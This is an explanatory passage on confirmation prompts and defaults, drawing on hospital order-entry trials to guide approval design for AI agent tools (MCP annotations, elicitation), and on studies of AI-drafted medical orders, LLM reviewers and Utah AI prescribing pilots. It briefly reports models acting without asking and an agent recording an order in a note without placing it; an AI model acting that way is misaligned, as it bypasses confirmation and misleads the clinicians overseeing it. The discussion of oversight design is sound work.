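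Testing revealed other faults. Some orders went through without the check appearing, and clinicians who had misidentified a patient could not place orders for that patient for the rest of the visit. The hospital fixed both. Re-entry added 6.2 seconds to each session, or 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it. Lombardi and colleagues cite 6.6 seconds for the version in the Adelman trial.

A plain confirmation may work better if people can't dismiss it at once. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied five emergency departments where a dialog asked providers to confirm the patient's identity and accepted an answer only after 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% right away, and the drop remained when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group. Two years later, after thousands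 of repetitions, the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the dialog was introduced.

That is almost twice the reduction from one click in the Adelman trial. The forced delay may be the reason, but the studies differ in other ways. Green and colleagues did not randomize anyone, and they studied only emergency departments. In the studies Garrod and colleagues reviewed, emergency departments had 142 to 202 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, compared with 32 to 61 in more general settings.

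Providers looked at the dialog for an average of 4.2 seconds, but preventing one retract-and-reorder event took nearly 1,300 dialogs, or 1.5 hours of physicians' time. If about three quarters of the events were real errors, as Adelman and colleagues found in their phone calls, preventing one error took about two hours.

Some hospitals reduced wrong-patient orders without adding a confirmation step. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, analyzed more than 2.5 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph. A newborn unit changed its temporary names from ones like "Babygirl Jackson" to ones like "Wendysgirl Jackson", using the mother's first name, and Columbia University reports a 36% fall in the odds of a wrong-patient order. Neither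 study was randomized. Still, a company with two databases called "billing" could rename them "billing-live" and "billing-test" in an afternoon, without distracting users from the remaining confirmation prompts.

### A block that delayed treatment

In the strictest of these checks, software at two Philadelphia hospitals refused the second order when clinicians ordered both warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination is dangerous because the antibiotic makes bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of the software, published in 2010.

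The trial assigned 985 clinicians to the block and 986 to the usual phone call. A clinician who triggered the block read that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. The clinician could get around the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

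The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the block group and 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them. Clinicians therefore reordered after 43% of alerts in the block group, about half the comparison group's 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar describe the block group as 88% less likely to reorder, but this refers to adjusted odds. The block still had by far the largest effect of any confirmation discussed here, although the effect declined steadily after the first three months.

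Four patients in the block group had their treatment disrupted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether the study was ethical, because it was so sure the block would work that it didn't want the comparison group to go without it.

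The alerts in the block group involved 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay. Nobody counted how many bleeds the block prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

Delays caused by an agent's tool can also do harm, so they need to be measured. Suppose the backup tool blocks any large deletion until an administrator approves it. If the storage fills up on a Saturday night and nobody answers, the database may stop accepting new records. People need a quick way to bypass the block in an emergency, and someone has to monitor how long blocked requests wait. The Philadelphia researchers found the four patients by checking for harm every month.

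### How agent software decides when to ask

Hospitals choose which orders trigger an alert, but with agents the client usually decides when to ask for confirmation, and it may have little information about the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets servers provide tool annotations, short labels that a client can use to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the MCP blog, lists four yes-or-no labels and the value a client should assume if the developer leaves one out.

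| Annotation | What it describes | Assumed if missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

These defaults are well chosen because a missing label results in an unnecessary prompt rather than a lost database. If the developer of `delete_backups` forgets the annotations, a client that follows the specification treats the command as potentially destructive and asks the user to confirm.

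Many servers come without annotations, so a client that followed every cautious default would ask for confirmation even before harmless lookups. Clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. The specification calls the annotations hints because a dishonest server can mislabel its tools.

According to the post's rough account, confirmation prompts are the most common use of annotations, but no MCP client displayed the annotations in the prompt to help the user decide. Most clients treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent to a sandbox, where it can do only limited damage. Corporate users want more detailed annotations than exist. GitHub offers a read-only mode that removes the need for many prompts, and about 17% of users turn it on.

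Letting the agent's model decide when to request confirmation is risky, because a hidden default gives the model no reason to request it. The tool or the client therefore has to trigger the request.

### A proposal to refine the annotations for each call

An annotation describes a whole tool, but the risk of a call often depends on its arguments. `delete_backups` is harmless in a dry run and destructive otherwise, so its developer has to label it destructive. Users then get the same warning for a preview as for a real deletion, and they learn from the previews that the warning means little.

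SEP-1862, the draft proposal for a `tools/resolve` request, is meant to fix this. SamMorrowDrums explains that the fixed annotations represent the worst case, which the server would refine for each call. For a dry run of the backup tool, the server could answer that the call is read-only, and the client could skip the prompt. A client that wasn't going to prompt the user could skip the `tools/resolve` request. The response would contain metadata about the tool but not the effective arguments, so it could tell the client that a deletion is destructive without showing that it applies to everything older than 30 days.

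Hidden defaults can also make the refined annotations wrong. When the agent leaves out `dry_run`, the call should be labeled read-only if the tool's default is true and destructive if it is false. The server therefore has to apply its defaults before it chooses the labels. If it looks only at the arguments the agent passed, it can label a destructive call read-only and cause the client to skip a confirmation prompt that was needed.

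SEP-1862 was opened in November 2025 and became a draft in February 2026, after one of the protocol's maintainers agreed to sponsor it. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, still lists it as a draft. One reviewer asked what a client should do if the returned definition described different parameters from the original, since the arguments might no longer be valid. Under the Model Context Protocol guidelines, the core maintainers next review the proposal formally and can accept it, reject it or send it back. Developers who need per-call decisions before then have to build them into their own tools.

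### Asking only when the answer matters

Elicitation already lets a server ask for confirmation only under certain conditions. In the bookshop example from the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python, the server asks only when the book is out of stock, and what happens next depends on the user's response.

- If the user answers yes, the shop orders the book on backorder.
- If the user answers no, the tool runs, finds the "no" and places no order.
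- If the user declines the question or closes it, the tool never runs, and the agent gets an error message saying that the question went unanswered.

An order goes through only if the item is in stock or the answer is "yes". The two kinds of refusal differ only in the information the agent receives. A developer can have the tool receive the refusal instead of an error when a question is declined, so that the tool can respond, perhaps by suggesting another title.

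When the book in the example is in stock, the server sets the confirmation to "yes" without asking anyone, so that the rest of the code can treat both cases alike. A log of the effective arguments would then show a confirmation that no person gave, which could mislead anyone who reads it later. A developer who wants to use the log as evidence of approval should record "not asked" as a separate value.

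The backup tool could skip confirmation for a dry run, and for deleting files that the server can restore for a month. If it asks about a permanent deletion and gets no answer, it should keep the files.

### Fewer prompts and more attention

An invented example shows how selective prompts might help. An agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of which contain an error. Under one policy, the client prompts the reviewer to confirm all 1,000. The reviewer, who has other work to do, examines 20% and clicks through the rest. Under the other policy, the client prompts for only 50 commands, chosen for their risk, which include 9 of the 10 errors. With so few prompts, the reviewer examines 80% of them.

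| | Ask about everything | Ask about 50 commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts containing an error | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Prompts examined | 200 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 2 | About 7 |
| Errors missed | 8 | About 3 |

The errors missed under the selective policy include the one that never produced a prompt. Even so, the reviewer catches more than three times as many errors under this policy with a fifth of the reading. If examining a prompt properly takes 30 seconds, the reviewer spends 50 minutes for each error caught under the first policy and just under 3 minutes under the selective one.

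The selection needn't be very good for this to work. If only 3 of the 10 errors were among the 50 prompts, a reviewer who examined 80% of the prompts would catch 2.4 errors, still more than 2. But the reviewer does have to examine a larger share of the prompts than before. Even with 9 of the 10 errors among the prompts, a reviewer who still examined only 20% would catch 1.8, slightly fewer than before, and would need to examine about 22% to break even.

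Reviewers may not pay more attention just because there are fewer prompts. The 2024 meta-analysis of interaction alerts found high override rates even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. People who have spent months clicking through prompts may keep the habit, and fewer prompts don't help if the remaining ones are still mostly irrelevant. In the example, nearly one prompt in five now contains an error, which should make a difference because a reviewer who reads the prompts soon finds one.

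The example also assumes that anyone who examines a prompt will recognize the error. If the wrong value is a hidden default, the reviewer won't catch it under either policy.

The share of prompts that people approve is a poor measure of how carefully they read. Under the first policy, a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100% of the commands, and a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A developer who sees an approval rate of 99.8% can't tell whether the agent makes very few mistakes or the reviewer isn't reading carefully. Under the selective policy, these rates are 100% and 82%, a difference a developer could notice. A more direct test is to plant some wrong commands in a test system and count how many the reviewers reject.

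### Choosing a confirmation for each default

The hospital figures can give a first idea of when a check is worth its time. Suppose a default is wrong in a fraction *m* of calls, a check takes *t* seconds and prevents a fraction *r* of the errors, and each error costs *H* seconds of someone's work to repair. The check pays for itself when

*m* × *r* × *H* > *t*.

Green and colleagues' dialog took 4.2 seconds and prevented about 30% of errors. Re-entry in the Adelman trial took 6.6 seconds and prevented about 40%. If a default is wrong in 1% of calls, a plain confirmation is worthwhile when an error wastes more than 4.2 / (0.01 × 0.3) = 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes. Re-entry takes another 2.4 seconds and prevents another 10% of errors, so it is the better choice when an error wastes more than 2.4 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes. If a default is wrong in one call in 1,000,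 both thresholds are ten times as high.

These thresholds are rough because they combine two studies with different designs and apply results on patient identity to default values. They also don't account for how each prompt reduces the attention users give to the next. But they suggest that harm alone is a poor way to decide which defaults need re-entry. Losing a year of backups is far worse than losing 40 minutes, so on this calculation every default in the backup tool that could contribute to such a loss would need re-entry, and users would soon have to retype values for every deletion.

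Consequential defaults are better divided by whether the user can supply the value. A user who already has a value in mind can type it without seeing the tool's default. If the user has never heard of the setting, the tool can only describe its effect and ask whether that is acceptable.

| Confirmation | When to use it | In the backup tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | A wrong value does little harm or is easy to undo | A search timeout; any setting in a dry run |
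| Plain confirmation | A wrong value does lasting harm, and the user can judge its effect but wouldn't know the setting | `include_snapshots` |
| Re-entry | A wrong value does lasting harm, several values are plausible, and the user knows which one they want | `older_than_days`; the choice between the live and test systems |

For the request to delete old billing backups, the tool would begin with the two values the user can supply.

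```
Before deleting old backups of "billing":

How old must a backup be?     [      ] days
Which system do you mean?     ( ) live   ( ) test

[Continue]   [Cancel]
```

The fields for the number of days and the system both start empty, and the prompt doesn't mention the 30-day default. Nobody chose that default, so the user's answer of 365 replaces it, which makes this an active choice. The server checks the user's choice of system against the computer's actual connection, much as the Adelman trial checked the patient's identity. If the user picks "test" and the computer is connected to the live system, the server stops and reports the mismatch.

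The server then works out the command again with the new age and asks for a plain confirmation of what is left: "Permanently delete 35 backups and their 35 snapshots? You won't be able to restore them." The user learns here that the snapshots would be deleted too. The button could stay inactive for two or three seconds, as in Green and colleagues' study, but we shouldn't expect a delay to make an unclear sentence clear.

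If the user's request already contains the number, as in "delete backups older than 365 days", the client can skip that field, because asking people to retype what they just wrote teaches them that the questions are pointless. The client should still ask if the agent inferred the number from a vaguer phrase.

Outside clearance suits commands that are almost never right, such as deleting the last remaining copy of a database. Whoever gives clearance should know what the data is for and see the complete command. If a tool needs clearance every day, the block is probably in the wrong place. The same goes for re-entry. If users have to type 365 every morning, the company should make 365 the default and ask only when the deletion looks unusual.

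## How far the hospital evidence applies to agents

A physician who signs a drug order and a user who approves a backup deletion both authorize a structured command that software has partly written, and both are usually short of time. Most of the values the software supplies are right, so people learn to accept them unread and miss the occasional wrong one. Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis found that defaults shift other kinds of decisions too, so this habit isn't specific to medicine.

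The hospital evidence gives good reason to expect that users of agents will approve some wrong values even when they can see them. It is a weaker guide to how often this will happen, because the rate depends on what the approver knows, who checks the command afterwards and how many commands there are.

### Differences that change the numbers

The table shows how far off a hospital figure is likely to be if someone applies it to agents unchanged.

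| Difference | Hospital figure | For agents, probably |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user reviews a command that the agent composed | How often people accept a wrong value they can see | An underestimate |
| The approval prompt may omit the value | How often people override a default | Uninformative |
| The tool runs at once, with no pharmacist or nurse | Share of wrong values that take effect | An underestimate |
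| An agent issues far more commands | Number of errors per person | An underestimate |
| Some actions can be undone | Harm per error | An overestimate for those actions, uninformative for permanent ones |
| The agent can ask about a missing value | How often software fills in a blank | An overestimate, if the agent can tell that something is missing |

Prescribers usually have a treatment in mind before the order screen opens, which is presumably why those in the Bronx trial so often overrode the 10-tablet default. A user who asks an agent to delete old backups may never have thought about snapshots, and so has nothing to compare with the value the tool fills in. That user is more like the community pharmacist in the phenytoin case, who saw only the finished prescription. A second reader can catch slips that the author misses only by knowing roughly what the order should be, and even the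 pharmacist, who had that training, filled the prescription.

The prescribing trials also tested only fields that prescribers could see, so they can't help predict what happens when the prompt leaves a value out.

In hospitals, other people check an order after the prescriber has signed it. According to *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, rigorous review can reduce medication errors by more than 50%, and China requires a review of every prescription before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. In the Sydney audit, however, staff had caught only 13% of the system-related errors. Removing a check that catches 13% of errors would let about 15% more through, and removing one that catches half would double the number. Many tools run a command as soon as the user approves it, so the correction needed to apply hospital error rates to agents could be anywhere in that range.

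Volume matters even if the error rate per command stays the same. If a default is wrong once in 1,000 uses, a physician who signs 50 orders a day with it will encounter a wrong value about once every 20 working days, while an agent that runs 5,000 commands a day with it will encounter about five a day. Nobody can carefully read 5,000 prompts a day, and the hospital trials didn't test anyone at that rate, so they can't show how attention holds up. One advantage of high volume is that a bad default can show up in a log within hours.

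A user can often restore a file from the trash, whereas a nurse can't take back a dose, so hospital figures overstate the harm from reversible agent actions if someone notices the mistake in time. The figures are a poor guide to permanent actions, because patients usually tolerate one late or extra dose, while a single mistake can permanently delete a backup. That tolerance is probably part of the reason 97% of the Pennsylvania incidents did no harm.

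An agent can also read a tool schema, notice that a value is missing and ask for it, which order-entry software rarely does. This should prevent some of the errors that occur in hospitals. But models in Liu and Han's test sometimes acted without asking, and a hidden default gives them no reason to ask.

### How software drafts a medical order

Hospital order entry and agent commands overlap in software that drafts a physician's orders from a conversation with the patient. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build such software. In its example, a doctor tells a patient with worsening heart failure to take 40 milligrams a day of Lasix, a drug that makes the body shed water. An order like this goes through four steps.

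1. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript with numbered turns.
2. A language model reads the transcript and writes a list of orders. Each has a description, a type (medication, lab test, imaging or follow-up), the reason for the order if the doctor gave one, and its provenance, meaning the turns in which the doctor gave the order.
3. The software or the clinician fills in any other details that the hospital's order form needs.
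4. The clinician reviews the finished order and signs it.

The competition tested only the second step. The correct answer for the Lasix order is "lasix 40 milligrams a day", listed with the reason and turns 126 and 127. It has no route, start time or duration, because the doctor didn't mention them. In the same conversation, the doctor orders a blood test for diabetes in "like a month or so", but the description in the correct answer contains only the name of the test. A system could get a perfect score and still send the hospital an order with no date. If the order-entry software filled the blank with today's date, the patient would have the test about a month early.

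Many of the details missing from AI-drafted clinical notes were never said aloud. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the facts missing from notes of 3,000 primary-care visits. About 33% of the missing facts, including doses, were only in the patient's record. The clinician had seen or measured another 32% without saying them aloud, and a further 11% were only implied. For example, a doctor who says "same as last time" may mean 500 milligrams of metformin twice a day.

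Software could look up the old dose in the record, but it would repeat any mistake there, as happened when the physician reordered 810 tablets of aspirin. It could use the hospital's standard order for the drug, which is a default and may not suit the patient. The model could also make up a dose or ask the clinician.

Cohen and colleagues tested a system that drafts the orders, asks one short question, gets an answer of at most five words and revises the draft. This improved the orders when the researchers had removed details from the transcript or made them vague. The answers came from a simulated clinician who had the correct orders, so a busy physician's answers might be less helpful.

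Asking questions also caused errors. The researchers examined 21,309 questions about notes and billing codes from real visits and found that 9% made the draft worse. In 40% of those cases, the answer contained nothing new, but the model rewrote the draft anyway. In another 32%, the answer added a detail, such as a dosage, that the visit didn't support. Similarly, an agent that asks about the age of the backups could change the database name while it rewrites the command.

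The clinician signs for the whole order, including anything the software filled in. The provenance field applies to the order as a whole, so it can't show which parts the doctor said. For example, the Lasix order would still point to turns 126 and 127 even if software had added the route.

### Accuracy of individual fields

The competition scored systems on 100 conversations. The table shows the two best entries, with each score out of 100.

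| What the score measures | WangLab (GPT-4) | silver_shaw (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding every order without inventing any | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| Type | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| Description | 66.8 | 64.1 |
| Provenance | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Reason | 29.5 | 41.3 |

The first row sets a ceiling for the others, since a system can't describe an order it missed. The type scores are close to that ceiling, so these systems rarely mistook a drug for a lab test once they had found the order. The description scores are about 12 to 15 points below the ceiling. Current models would probably do better on every row. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil et al., 2025), which introduced the order data, notes that models sometimes merged several lab tests into one order when the doctor had listed them together.

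Dose and frequency are scored only as part of the description. The description score depends on how many words the draft shares with the correct answer, so a dangerous draft can score well. "Lasix 40 milligrams twice a day" would score 91% against the correct "lasix 40 milligrams a day", although it doubles the daily dose. A draft that said only "lasix" and left the dose to the doctor would score 33%. This score rewards guessing, as does the benchmark score that Liu and Han examined.

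*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents working directly in patient records, using de-identified records in a test system and 100 tasks based on real consultations. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on an average run but only 28% in all three runs. This inconsistency is another difference from order-entry software, whose 8 a.m. start time is the same every day, so staff can learn to watch for it.

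The benchmark's scripts check details such as drug, dose and frequency, but the published results group failures into broader categories. Placing orders accounted for 19.4% of GPT-5.5's failed checks and clinical reasoning for 42.5%. The reasoning failures were often near misses in which the model left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. The most common ordering failure was writing the right order in the note without placing it, so a physician who read only the note would think the patient was getting the drug.

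*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers could catch such errors. This matters for agents because an automated reviewer might replace some of the missing pharmacists and nurses. Ghafouri took correct runs from a simulated health record and put one error into each copy, such as a tenfold dose, a wrong unit or a skipped lab test. Six AI models then reviewed the correct and faulty versions separately. For errors that didn't change the agent's final answer, the middle column below shows the share of faulty copies the models flagged minus the share of correct runs they flagged.

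| What the AI reviewers saw | Faulty flagged minus correct flagged (percentage points) | Correct runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task and the final answer | −1 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls as well | 46 | 39% |
| The record's responses as well | 81 | 7% |

In Ghafouri's tests, AI reviewers that saw only the final answer did no better than chance. Seeing the tool calls helped them a great deal, and so did seeing the patient data that the agent had received. The same may be true of people who approve commands, though Ghafouri didn't test them. Together, the AI reviewers and a rule-based checker that could read the full record caught 97% of the inserted errors. The rate would probably be lower in everyday use, because the checker's rules covered many of the kinds of error that Ghafouri had inserted. The benchmark's own grader, however, accepted all 38 runs with skipped lab tests.

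None of these studies separates values by whether they came from the doctor, the record, the model or a default, so their scores can't show how often a drafted order contains a wrong default or how often a clinician signs such an order.

Clinicians correct AI drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters and found that the most common edits were to clinical facts, including orders (40.0%) and medication prescriptions (27.3%). But the clinicians were editing notes, not orders awaiting a signature, and a count of corrections leaves out the errors they missed.

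### The Utah acne pilot

A pilot in Utah combines a short list of permitted treatments with physician review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the state approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. The system uses photos of the patient's face and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). It can prescribe only topical drugs and doesn't treat severe acne. Physician oversight loosens in three stages.

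1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions each week.

Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, the patient may use the wrong cream for a day or so, and in the third for a week or longer if the prescription isn't in the sample. This is easier to accept for a skin cream than for phenytoin, because a patient can usually stop using a cream before it does much harm. The short list also rules out extreme errors, but the system can still choose a permitted treatment that is wrong for the patient.

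Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they saw each recommendation before forming their own opinion, some of them may have accepted it as they would a pre-filled field. The first stage of the pilot has the same weakness, since the physician reviews a complete prescription instead of writing one.

The early stages are also too small to rule out rare errors. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). After 500 more patients without a serious error, the limit would be about 0.5%.

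The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's twelve-month contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), explicitly doesn't endorse the technology. It binds the company to a safety protocol that can change only if all parties sign a written amendment. Few software teams control changes to a tool's defaults that strictly. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises questions under federal law, which a state can't waive, such as whether the system is a medical device that needs approval.

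An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, limits the AI to renewing existing prescriptions. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and left the other 28% for a physician to decide. Each renewal recommendation also went to a physician. The AI may not change a treatment plan, so it can't introduce a new dose. But a renewal repeats the old dose, so someone still has to notice if that dose is wrong or out of date.

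Neither pilot shows that constraint and review work well together. The acne pilot doesn't compare the system with physicians working alone, or a short list with a longer one. Creams for mild acne seldom cause serious harm, so a year without injuries would be unsurprising even if the reviews caught very little.
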